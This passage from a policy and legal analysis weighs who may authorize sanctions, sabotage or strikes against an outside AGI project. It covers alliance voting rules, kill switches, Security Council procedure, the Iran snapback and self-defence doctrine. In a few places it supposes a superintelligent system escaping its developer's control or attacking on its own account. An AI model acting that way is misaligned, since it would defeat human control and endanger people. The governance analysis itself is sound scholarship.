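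The project may lose a lot of working time if a minority can stop it, however. Three members that can switch it off can do so again as soon as it restarts, so it can run only while at least seven of the nine are content. The same three could use the switch over a grievance unrelated to safety, such as their share of computing power, which the organisation would allot by quota. Tom Davidson, who writes about AI strategy, openly proposes something similar, in which America's allies would hold kill switches over its data centres and use them if it withdrew their access to AI. The multi-sovereign proposal relies on the size of the minority to prevent abuse, since neither one state nor a handful could act. That is reasonable in a large membership, but in an alliance of nine the minority could be just three states. The thirty-day lapse in MIRI's draft would help if renewing the minority's order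 required a majority.

A bigger limitation is that an off-switch works only on hardware that has one. If the tenth state's company bought its chips before the switches existed, or makes its own, its training can continue even if the three members vote to stop it. The author expects China to depend less on foreign chips in the coming years. Barnett and Scher think an off-switch regime may need early agreements against secret projects, and they suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. States can hide a great deal even under such a ban. The author notes that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while about 40,000 people worked in its secret weapons programme, and that the West learned the programme's true scale only from defectors. The 30% rule would therefore mainly govern projects inside the system. Against a real outsider, the members would have only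 economic pressure and, as a last resort, force.

Any state with the means could use that force in an extreme case, without a vote. The author deliberately keeps this right outside the institution, as a remedy if somebody captures the institution. Like the Center for AI Safety, the author would put data centres far from cities. A state should strike only after milder steps have failed. It should announce its thresholds early but keep them ambiguous, so that it never has to attack just to show that it meant what it said. The warnings are meant to bring rivals into an arrangement that benefits them too, an idea the author takes partly from Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025).

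The middle-power plan calls for clear lines with fixed responses. The other proposal differs here, and there are good reasons for both approaches. A clear line lets members know what they are consenting to, but it gives an outsider reason to stop just short of it and may oblige the members to escalate at a bad moment. An ambiguous threshold leaves room for judgement, but it also leaves members without a definite agreement. When a case arises, they will argue about whether it is one they meant, and any member with missiles can settle the matter by striking without the others' consent.

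Members that do not strike would have little protection from retaliation. The author argues that the United States would probably not use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional French strike on American data centres, partly because Ukraine has struck inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response and partly because France could retaliate in kind. Most alliance members have no nuclear weapons, and under this rule they would also have no vote on the strike.

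The author doubts that France would start applying this kind of pressure before AI systems were doing much of AI research, but thinks there would still be time, because the author estimates that a country with AGI would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage. That estimate applies to the fear that the builder will dominate other countries. Members who fear that the builder will lose control of its system cannot count on having those years.

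## The view that the members must agree first

On this view, no member may act against an outside project until enough of the others have seen the evidence in that case and consented.

### Why the other members should have a say

A government that will suffer the consequences of a decision has a claim to take part in it. Any of the nine members may suffer retaliation for a strike. No treaty clause can remove that risk, so the alliance can only let the members help decide whether to take it.

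Asking first benefits the attacker, because partners that agreed to an operation are more likely to open their airspace, share the cost and keep an embargo going afterwards. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the UN Security Council had approved. The United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. Approval was not the only difference, since in 1991 Iraq had already invaded Kuwait and rich neighbouring countries had a strong reason to pay.

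A vote also makes it harder to attack for private reasons. A member that wants to destroy a competitor has to argue that the competitor endangers every member, and the other eight governments, which have different interests, then examine that argument. But this only guards against motives that the members do not share. If all nine are building AGI together, each gains when the main competitor's data centre is destroyed, and a unanimous vote may reflect only that shared interest.

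Finally, a joint decision may look less like aggression to countries that are not involved. If nine governments with different friends and enemies reach the same conclusion, those countries have some reason to think the evidence was good. The state whose project is targeted will be harder to convince, particularly if all nine are allies of its main rival.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research nonprofit, has worked out voting rules for a joint project in unusual detail. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English with nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which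 would ideally have a monopoly on AGI. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and, according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

The model for this view is Intelsat, the organisation that built the global satellite communications system in the 1960s. The United States could have built the system alone, but it gave up some control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and that the interim agreements kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But on fourteen important matters it needed a further 12.5% from other members, which meant at least some European support. In practice the members took most decisions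 unanimously.

In the AGI version, votes follow equity. The United States gets 52% and the eight other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, which have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the proposal, two thirds of the founders as well. The draft treaty omits the condition about founders, which changes who can stop a strike:

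| Rule | Can the United States approve alone? | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | Yes | Only the United States |
| Two thirds of votes (draft treaty) | No | The United States, or others with more than a third of the votes |
| Two thirds of votes and of founders (summary) | No | The same, or any four founders |

Under the summary's rule, six of the nine founders must agree, so any four of the smaller ones can block a decision. Under the draft treaty, all eight smaller founders together could not block one, because they hold 15% and would need more than 18 further points from other states to exceed a third. The United States and the remaining shareholders would have 85%, enough to approve a strike that every other founder opposed. Nothing passes without the United States under either version, because everyone else together has only 48%.

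If all nine founders agree, they hold 67% of the votes, a third of a point more than they need. Losing one founder would probably leave them short. The eight smaller founders hold just under 1.9% each on average, so without one of them the rest would have about 65.1% and would need another 1.5 points from outside the founding group. The United States and five smaller founders of average size would satisfy the condition about founders but would hold only 61.4%, more than five points short. China, which Forethought wants to encourage to join, could hold some of the missing votes.

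These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but companies and individuals receive profits without votes. Every point they buy raises each state's share of the votes that remain. If *c* points of equity carry no vote, the American share is 52/(100 − *c*):

| Equity without votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| 10 points | 57.8% |
| 22 points | 66.7% |
| 23 points (everything for sale) | 67.5% |
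| 33 points (everything the founders do not hold) | 77.6% |

If companies bought 22 of the 23 points for sale, the United States could therefore pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Fewer points might be enough, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing would have equity but no votes. If the whole 10% carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 points. If unsold equity had no votes either, the United States would start with 77.6% of the votes.

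Intelsat's own formula avoids this problem. The 1964 agreement appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). For important matters, it required a total at least 12.5 votes above the largest member's, rather than a fixed share, so the United States needed partners however large its share was. An AGI treaty could copy that clause or restore the condition about founders.

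### Which rule would cover a strike

The draft treaty does not mention force against outsiders. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include enforcing the project's agreements and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing. A country that loses its good standing loses all AI-related trade, so an embargo on the tenth state would need a two-thirds vote. A strike would need one only if it counted as enforcing the agreements, which the tenth state never accepted. All other decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

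Read literally, the draft would require the United States to win allied votes before cutting off the tenth state's chips, but not before bombing that state's data centre. Forethought probably did not intend this, since the note is about building AGI. But the draft does not specify who decides whether a decision is major. If that is also an ordinary question, the United States can answer it alone. The project does promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of a state in good standing, which would rule out sabotage by AI but perhaps not an air raid with ordinary bombs.

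Forethought does mention force in another context. It lists cyberattacks, kinetic strikes on data centres and even war, if the Americans pursued AGI alone, among the threats that might persuade the United States to join. If allies can imagine striking American data centres to get a joint project, they should also specify in its treaty who may strike data centres belonging to anyone else.

A voting rule also does little if members remain free to act outside it. The project would have no air force, so a member could send its own aircraft and say that the project was not involved. Prior agreement therefore needs an enforceable ban on acting alone. One possible means of enforcement is the set of kill switches that Forethought's design puts on the project's data centres, to which the leaders of every founding state would have access. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing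 the project, but allies could also threaten to use them if the United States attacked someone without their consent. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

### Making the case beforehand and answering for it afterwards

Forethought's rules cover how votes are counted but not what evidence the voters should see. Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 proposal, written after the invasion of Iraq with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction in mind, is mainly about evidence. Under it, a state that wants to use preventive force must first present its evidence to the Security Council. The state must also enter a contract with a diverse group of states and agree that an impartial body will examine the operation afterwards.

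That body checks whether the state's earlier statements were accurate and whether the state's force was proportionate. Buchanan and Keohane returned to these rules in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011). They added that states with doubts should be able to question the advocates of action beforehand, and that investigators should have free access to the country afterwards.

If the reviewers found the attack unjustified, the attacker would pay compensation. Since a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could place assets in escrow before acting. The United States and Iran used escrow when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. An attacker that had occupied the country would also lose much of its authority there. States that opposed the action can face penalties too. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) explains that if the review vindicates the attacker, states that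 stayed out could have to pay for reconstruction or help to keep the peace.

In the nine-member case, a cabinet that objected only to protect its gas supply would then be taking a financial risk. But a review works much better after a false alarm than after a missed threat. After a mistaken strike, investigators could question the company's engineers and examine whatever records survived the bombing. If the objectors had prevented the strike and the company had built a superintelligence that escaped its control, there might be no survivors to hold a review or collect the fine.

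An attacker with a seat on the Security Council could try to veto the findings. To prevent this, *The Preventive Use of Force* adapts an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck. The Council would decide beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so they would need the support of nine of its fifteen members and could not be vetoed. MIRI's draft agreement could use a similar clause, since it may let the United States and China block findings against themselves.

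If the Council blocked the action, the states that wanted it could take their case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own procedures for hearing it and reviewing the result. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of this option. Democratic leaders answer to their own voters and may give too little weight to the harm they do abroad. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a military alliance against them and cooperate less on other things. When one of the two scholars attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about a similar plan, the Chinese participants loudly rejected it. An AI alliance would have even more to lose, because it might need China's cooperation to limit AI development.

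Buchanan and Keohane now preferred to have a state consent in advance to intervention on its territory by countries of its choosing. The arrangement was meant for coups and atrocities, and nine votes in the Security Council could cancel it. A small state that hosts a foreign company's data centre could conceivably sign something similar, in case the company defied its orders to stop. This would add the consent of the host, the tenth state, to that of the alliance's nine members, but it would not help if the host supported the project.

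### Objections to the 2004 proposal

Steven Lee argues in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that Buchanan and Keohane never show how a state can be liable to attack for aggression that others only expect. Their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), argues that an appropriate institutional process could justify such an attack, but a careful procedure does not make an innocent target liable. Buchanan later gave a better answer, which Banta quotes: preventive force can be self-defence against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". This argument applies fairly well to a company training a system it may be unable to control, because the company is already imposing the risk. It applies less well when the fear is that the tenth state will keep control of the system and one day use it for conquest.

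Others doubt that the procedure would produce good decisions. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough*, points out that groups do not always reason better than individuals and that a state considering war will be reluctant to share all its intelligence. He adds that excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, as Buchanan wants, would rule out nearly every state able to use the procedure, including the United States. Reluctance to share intelligence would be a particular problem for an AI alliance, in which perhaps one or two members would have sources inside the company. If eight governments voted on the basis of one member's summary, their vote would provide less scrutiny than eight independent assessments.

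Buchanan replies that critics assume today's incentives, which the new rules would change. A state that wants allies and credibility would have reason to accept a review. That seems plausible for a middle power, but less so for one with 52% of the votes. The political theorist Richard Tuck argues that only something close to a world sovereign could bind strong states. David Luban, a philosopher, fears that any general permission for preventive war would lead to too many wars, and notes that the institutions meant to restrain it do not exist. Banta regards the debate as a stalemate because nobody can test institutions that do not yet exist. Nine allies could at least try the escrow and the review among themselves without reforming the United Nations.

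Banta's own objection is that better consent does not improve the aftermath. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq with solid evidence, a democratic coalition and an agreed review. By a common rule of thumb, stabilizing the country would have taken more than 500,000 troops, and the United States never had 200,000 there. If it had asked for half a million beforehand, it would have seemed intent on conquest. A strike on a data centre requires no occupation, so the objection is weaker here. It would be stronger if the company rebuilt the data centre and the members had to choose between bombing it again every year and removing the government that protected the company.

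### How a veto weakens the threat

The members' threat will not deter the tenth state if it concludes that nine governments will never agree to attack, as it may. Suppose that its government gains *G* if the project survives and loses *L* if the members destroy it, and that it puts the chance of an attack at *q*. It does better to stop only if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). The chance of an attack therefore has to exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 80% if the gain is four times the loss.

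Suppose each member has a 90% chance of agreeing to act, independently of the others. The chance that all nine agree is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, while the chance that at least six agree is about 99%. If the tenth state frightens one member so badly that that member's probability of agreeing falls to 30%, the chance of unanimity drops to 13%, but the chance of finding six falls only to 97%. Real governments read the same reports and watch one another, so they would agree more often than this calculation suggests. Even so, giving every member a veto makes a threat much less credible than the members' general willingness to act would imply.

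Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that 90% is optimistic. Brookings (2016) describes discussions in which the participants stressed how dire it would be if countries like Iran acquired nuclear weapons, yet even Americans and Europeans could not agree that preemptive action was necessary. The disagreement over Iraq had made them warier. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty with a danger that is newer and harder to see.

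Yet states keep choosing strict rules for security matters. According to a rough research note, *lit review of some international organisations*, a study of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 found that those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. The note adds that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted on something that harms them. For a state that might face the retaliation, avoiding that risk can easily matter more.

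A veto can also prevent a disaster. *The Preventive Use of Force* quotes Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation, who compared the Security Council's veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". The veto stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. An alliance might want the same protection if its strongest members disagree about bombing a nuclear-armed state. Wider consent also makes some threats more credible, such as the threat of an embargo that every chip supplier has approved.

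### Delegation, deadlines and abstention

An alliance can reduce the power of a single veto without giving up prior agreement altogether. Each method weakens consent in a different way:

| Remedy | What a hesitant member can still do | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate the decision beforehand | Set limits, or withdraw the delegation | Covert sabotage |
| Count silence as consent after a deadline | Object openly and in time | Sanctions |
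| Lower the threshold after a deadline | Delay the decision and look for allies | Sanctions, slower crises |
| Let dissenters abstain | Stay out of the action | Sanctions, actions by volunteers |

Under prior delegation, the members let a small committee decide within agreed limits. Unlike an automatic red line, this lets someone judge the particular case, and it limits how many people know about a secret operation. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that changes in domestic opinion or international alignments can undermine even sincere promises to intervene, so they want clear triggers. They would also let a legitimate government that has invited intervention revoke the invitation at will. If alliance members could revoke a delegation as freely, a frightened cabinet could do so mid-crisis and regain its veto. A notice period would prevent this, but it could also commit a newly elected government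 to a war its voters had rejected.

Deadlines put pressure on governments that would rather not decide. If silence counts as consent after ten days, a divided cabinet must either object in public or let the measure proceed. A government willing to object can still block it. Intelsat's deadline was stronger because it lowered the threshold. On some matters, if the committee had not decided within sixty days, the votes required beyond the American share fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. The United States still needed some allied support, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay a decision but not block it indefinitely.

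The nine members could likewise require unanimity for two weeks and six votes after that. Members that want to strike might then wait for the deadline instead of trying to persuade the others. A government's silence is also weak evidence that it consents to a war, since it may have just lost an election or its parliament may not have met yet. The rule is easier to defend for an embargo, because a government that missed the deadline can still ask its partners to lift it.

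Abstention lets a member decline to take part without stopping the others. Intelsat took its ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so members that abstained did not count against a proposal. But with weighted votes, if Forethought's two-thirds requirement counted only the votes cast, the United States could pass a major decision alone whenever states holding 22 points abstained.

States may give up a veto more readily if they have an acceptable fallback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips with built-in rules that a fixed number of states could change together. A state that disliked the new rules could return to a basic set that allowed most uses of its chips, but not AI research and development. Major powers would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

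For sanctions, the equivalent would be for an abstaining member to keep its ordinary trade with the tenth state while promising not to resell restricted chips. For a strike, there may be no equivalent. An abstaining member can close its airspace to the attackers and publish its objections, but the tenth state decides whether to believe it.

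## The view that only the UN Security Council may authorize force

On this view, the members can decide whether they want to use force, but only the UN Security Council can permit them to. Even if all nine members voted to bomb the data centre in the tenth state, the strike would be illegal without the Council's permission.

### Why the members' own vote is not enough

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form* (Hakimi 2018) lists the exceptions that most lawyers accept. A state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorization, or in self-defence. An alliance's vote is not one of these exceptions, and if no member may bomb an outside state by itself, the members do not gain that right by acting together.

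An alliance's members cannot use a treaty to give themselves a legal right to attack an outsider. A treaty does not bind a state that never joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other agreement. The article on protective actions in MIRI's draft agreement can stop the parties from punishing one another for a strike on an outsider, but it cannot make the strike lawful.

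MIRI's draft agreement looks legally sounder when the attacker and the target have both signed it, because a state may consent in advance to foreign force on its own territory. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) cites a treaty that allows French troops to enter Monaco without the prince's approval if a grave and immediate threat has interrupted the work of its government. The manual, which Graham produced with a group of international lawyers, adds that a state may withdraw its consent at any time without giving a reason. A party to MIRI's draft could therefore revoke its consent when it learned that an attack was imminent, even though leaving the agreement takes twelve months.

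The Council can authorize force against a danger that is still months away. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, calls this undisputed, whereas only a minority of states and scholars accept that a state may use preventive force on its own judgement. To stay within the law, the alliance's nine members must therefore go to the Council and persuade governments that may not share their interest in destroying a competitor. Authorization also helps a hesitant member, which can then lend an air base without helping others break the law.

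Graham points out that the Council is a political body that may decline to put a matter on its agenda and need not give reasons for its decisions, and that no other UN body can overturn its findings of fact. It could authorize a strike on weak evidence, or ignore strong evidence, because of a bargain unrelated to AI. Deeks describes the idea that the Council acts as a kind of jury, testing a state's claim that another threatens the peace, but this idea gives the Council too much credit.

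### Taking an AI case through the Security Council

If the tenth state were a mid-sized country and the nine members asked the Council to stop the company there, they would rely on Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace.

Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has a lot of freedom in deciding what qualifies. By Graham's account, it has found threats to the peace in civil strife, human rights violations and military coups, and in 2001 it applied the term to international terrorism in general. It could likewise declare any uncontrolled attempt to build superintelligence a threat to the peace, before anyone knew which company would make the attempt. The finding would bind every UN member but would not yet authorize any action.

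Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without settling who is right. For instance, it could tell the tenth state to suspend the training run and admit inspectors for sixty days. This may be the most useful step in an AI case, because a pause destroys nothing and a government that thinks the company is exaggerating can vote for it without accepting the company's claims. If the tenth state refuses, the Council must take the refusal into account.

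The next step is sanctions under Article 41, which can interrupt trade, transport and communications. A binding Council decision would oblige every UN member to stop supplying the company, including chip-making countries that had stayed out of the alliance, whereas an embargo by the alliance's nine members would bind only them.

Under Article 42, the Council may turn to force if sanctions have failed or if it thinks they would fail. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. Instead, the Council authorizes willing states to take "all necessary measures", its usual euphemism for force, as it did in Libya in 2011. Graham counts about 170 such authorizations since 1990, many of them renewals. They permit states to act but do not order them to, so even with a Council resolution, the alliance's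 nine members would still have to decide among themselves whether to strike and which of them should fly the mission.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it, though they may abstain without blocking it. If all five vote in favour, at least four of the ten elected members must join them. Any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their votes.

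Article 27 of the UN Charter, which sets the Council's voting rules, also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement, not in votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against its own AI project. The leading projects are in the United States and China, so the Council could act almost anywhere except in the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. A permanent member could also veto action against a project in a smaller state it chose to protect.

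The veto protects a permanent member that attacks an AI project as well as one that builds one. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the Council's response after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. The Council condemned Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states and Jordan by thirteen votes to none. A Russian draft urging all sides to stop fighting got four votes, and the United States could have vetoed it if it had got the nine it needed. This offers some comfort to the alliance member on the tenth state's border, since the Council may at least condemn missiles that land there. But the Council cannot punish the governments best able to bomb a data centre without its permission.

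The nine also cannot avoid the need for Council authorization by calling themselves a regional organisation. Article 53 allows the Council to work through regional bodies, but forbids them to take enforcement action without its authorization, unless they act in collective self-defence or with the consent of the state concerned. An alliance stretching from the Netherlands to Japan would also have trouble qualifying as regional.

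Members might instead strike first and hope for approval later. The Council has sometimes authorized force after a regional organisation had already used it, as in Kosovo in 1999, and Hakimi shows that it can also lend an operation some legal authority through a press release or a statement by its president. When the United States struck a Syrian airfield in 2017 after a chemical attack, other governments overwhelmingly supported the strike even though none of the accepted exceptions applied. Hope of later approval is still a poor basis for planning a strike on an AI project, because the Council issues press releases and presidential statements by consensus, and a permanent member would refuse if it were the target or the target's patron.

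### Three ways round a veto

The General Assembly's 1950 resolution Uniting for Peace allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. Any nine Council members can vote to call an emergency session, which can meet within a day. That vote is procedural, so it cannot be vetoed. The Assembly met in this way in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, and in 2022, after Russia vetoed one on its invasion of Ukraine.

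The procedure is fast enough for an AI emergency, but as Graham stresses, the Assembly can only recommend. It cannot oblige a chip supplier to join an embargo, and on the usual view it cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. The resolution also provides for armed force only in cases of a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, while a company training a model is at most a threat to the peace. An Assembly vote would still help with sanctions, which states may impose without one and which work better when more states take part.

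A more radical proposal would take the veto away from states that break the rules. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activity. He insisted on swift and certain punishment for any state that broke its promise not to make atomic weapons, with no veto to protect it. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

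The Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes and was three years from testing its own bomb, refused. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, thought Moscow would see the clause on punishment as an attempt to win UN backing for an American threat of war. Whichever of the two leading powers was behind in AI would probably refuse a treaty with the same clause. Even without a veto, a vote to punish the Soviet Union by force would have been a vote for a world war. Abolishing the veto would also require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

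The third method keeps the veto but reverses what happens when the Council does nothing. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, ended the earlier UN sanctions, but any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. Once notice was given, a permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, and no other member could veto their return.

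### How the snapback worked in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this mechanism, known as the snapback, in August 2025. They pointed to a stock of enriched uranium more than forty times the agreed limit. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) follows the sequence up to the second vote:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
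|---|---|
| 28 August | The three European states notify the Council, which starts the thirty days |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal by six months fails by the same vote |
| 28 September | The sanctions return, in the view of the three European states |
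| 18 October | Resolution 2231 expires, and the sanctions with it, in the view of China, Iran and Russia |

Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to veto it. Three governments had decided that Iran had failed to perform, and their decision would take effect unless at least nine Council members voted to override it and no permanent member vetoed the override.

China, Iran and Russia disputed all of it. They argued that the Europeans had acted in bad faith, since Iran had just agreed with the UN's nuclear inspectors on how to resume cooperation. They also said that governments which had failed to deliver the promised trade could not enforce the rest of the bargain. Their most precise objection was that the Europeans had not completed the deal's own dispute procedure. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran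 Sanctions Relief*, the British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had earlier argued the opposite, telling Iran that it could not reduce its commitments before completing the same procedure.

The UN sanctions on Iran were formally restored, but the committee that should oversee them has been largely blocked. It decides by consensus, so any member can stop a proposal by objecting within ten days. This has let China and Russia, which could not veto the return of the sanctions, block nearly everything the committee might do. In April 2026 they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the expert panel that investigates breaches, according to Security Council Report. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported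 in September that the committee still had no chair and no experts. States that accept the sanctions can enforce them, but others can argue that the law supports their refusal.

An AI version could put an embargo on every state that hosts unmonitored training of frontier models, suspend it for each state that accepts inspection, and let any of several governments restore it. A deadlocked committee might do less harm here than with Iran, because a few countries make most of the advanced chips and could enforce an embargo by themselves, at least against a target that makes none. But the dispute procedure in the Iran deal could take 50 days and the notice period adds another 30, which is too long if superintelligence follows within weeks of AI systems taking over AI research.

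Getting such a resolution adopted would be harder still. The United States and China would have to vote for an embargo aimed mainly at themselves, which they could not later veto, whereas Iran had no seat on the Council in 2015. China and Russia also supported the snapback that year, and other states later used it against their wishes. That snapback restored only sanctions, and nobody has created one for the use of force.

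### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself without waiting for the Council "if an armed attack occurs", provided that it reports what it does. The right lasts until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Alliance members that want to strike an outside project without a resolution therefore have to argue that they are defending themselves.

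The classic test of when a state may use force before it is attacked comes from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Deeks cites the political scientist Michael Doyle's remark that hardly any use of force in history has met this standard. An alliance strike that has every member's consent will almost always fail the test, because if nine cabinets have had time to debate the strike and vote on it, there was a moment for deliberation.

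States disagree about how literally to take Webster. Graham quotes the German government's position that a strike on a prospective attacker who has not yet begun an attack is not self-defence. Australia's attorney general argued in 2017 that a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Both countries are among the nine founders in Forethought's design for a joint project, and their lawyers might give opposite advice even if their ministers believed the same intelligence report.

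The law professor Michael Schmitt sets out the more permissive test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must be irrevocably committed to an attack and capable of carrying it out, and the defender must be at its last chance to act effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis without the Council's authorization. Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as "preventive sabotage by rivals", so by their definition, sabotage that amounts to force falls in the category with the least legal support.

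An AI project might meet the third condition, but it is hard to see how it would meet the other two, because training a model does not commit a government to an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen think Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

Alliance members are most likely to agree on the fear of losing control, but that fear fits the law on armed attack worst. Graham says that an armed attack must be deliberate, not accidental or negligent, and a company that lets a system escape has been negligent at worst. Many states accept that a private group can commit an armed attack, though France, Brazil and the African Union do not. Graham's definition of such a group covers only persons, so it excludes an AI system that attacks on its own account. The fear that the tenth state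 will use superintelligence for conquest fits better, because conquest would at least be deliberate.

### The argument from speed and irreversibility

Supporters of early action reply, for example in If Anyone Builds It, that the speed of the threat justifies acting sooner. By the time a superintelligent system appeared to attack, no defence might be possible. The last chance to stop it may come even earlier, because a company that has finished training a system can copy it to other sites, and destroying the data centre then achieves little.

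Lawyers and officials have argued before that new weapons justify acting earlier in self-defence. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer whom Deeks quotes, argues that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional one would not. Deeks adds that cyberattacks move so fast that a state that waited until the last moment might be unable to stop them. In 1946, an American report on atomic energy proposed that "armed attack" should include some of the steps taken before a bomb is dropped. That December, during the negotiations on the Baruch Plan, a report to the Security Council said that a violation of atomic controls might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

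These precedents help less than they seem to. The 1946 report to the Council concerned a state that had accepted controls and then broken them, whereas the tenth state has accepted none. When Schmitt applied his test to Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, he was willing to count a nuclear weapon that Iran might soon acquire and hide underground. He put the risk of misreading Iran's intentions on Iran because its leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, but a company that promises its investors a superintelligence has made no such threat. Even in Iran's case, he found Israel's position only arguable, and thought the opposite position arguable too, since Iran and the United States were due to hold talks two days later.

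The argument from speed also justifies too many attacks. If building superintelligence is an armed attack on everyone, every state has a right to bomb the leading laboratories in California and Beijing, and the tenth state has a right to bomb the alliance's joint project. Members could answer that their project is safe, but every builder would say the same. Only a body outside the race could decide whom to believe, so the question goes back to the Council.

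The legal position is worse if the company was not building anything dangerous. In that case no armed attack was coming, and the strike was itself an armed attack. The tenth state could then lawfully defend itself against the member that struck.

### When members may defend one another

Article 51 also allows collective self-defence, in which states that are not under attack help one that is. They need that state's consent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the state must declare that it has been attacked and request help. Graham doubts that a formal declaration is necessary, but knows of no case of collective self-defence without a request.

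In an alliance this gives the threatened member a veto of its own. If the evidence suggests that the tenth state would use its system against the member on its border, the other eight cannot strike on that member's behalf while it objects. It might well object, since it expects to suffer the first retaliation. If the system would endanger all nine equally, each could claim self-defence without a request, but each would have to show that the threat to itself was imminent.

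States may give this consent in advance, as NATO's members do in the clause that treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Such a clause determines who will help after an armed attack, but it cannot change what counts as one because, as Graham says, a treaty cannot expand the right of self-defence. Members of the middle-power plan, which would declare the most dangerous AI research equivalent to an armed attack, would therefore be signalling their view to outsiders without gaining any new rights.

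### Sanctions and sabotage

The law is much more permissive about measures short of force:

| Measure | Main legal limit | Whose permission the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Trade treaties and other promises to the target | Nobody's |
| Cyber sabotage below the level of force | The ban on coercive intervention and, for many states, sovereignty | Nobody's if it breaks neither rule, otherwise the target's |
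| Strike | The Charter's ban on force | The Security Council's or the target's, unless it is self-defence |

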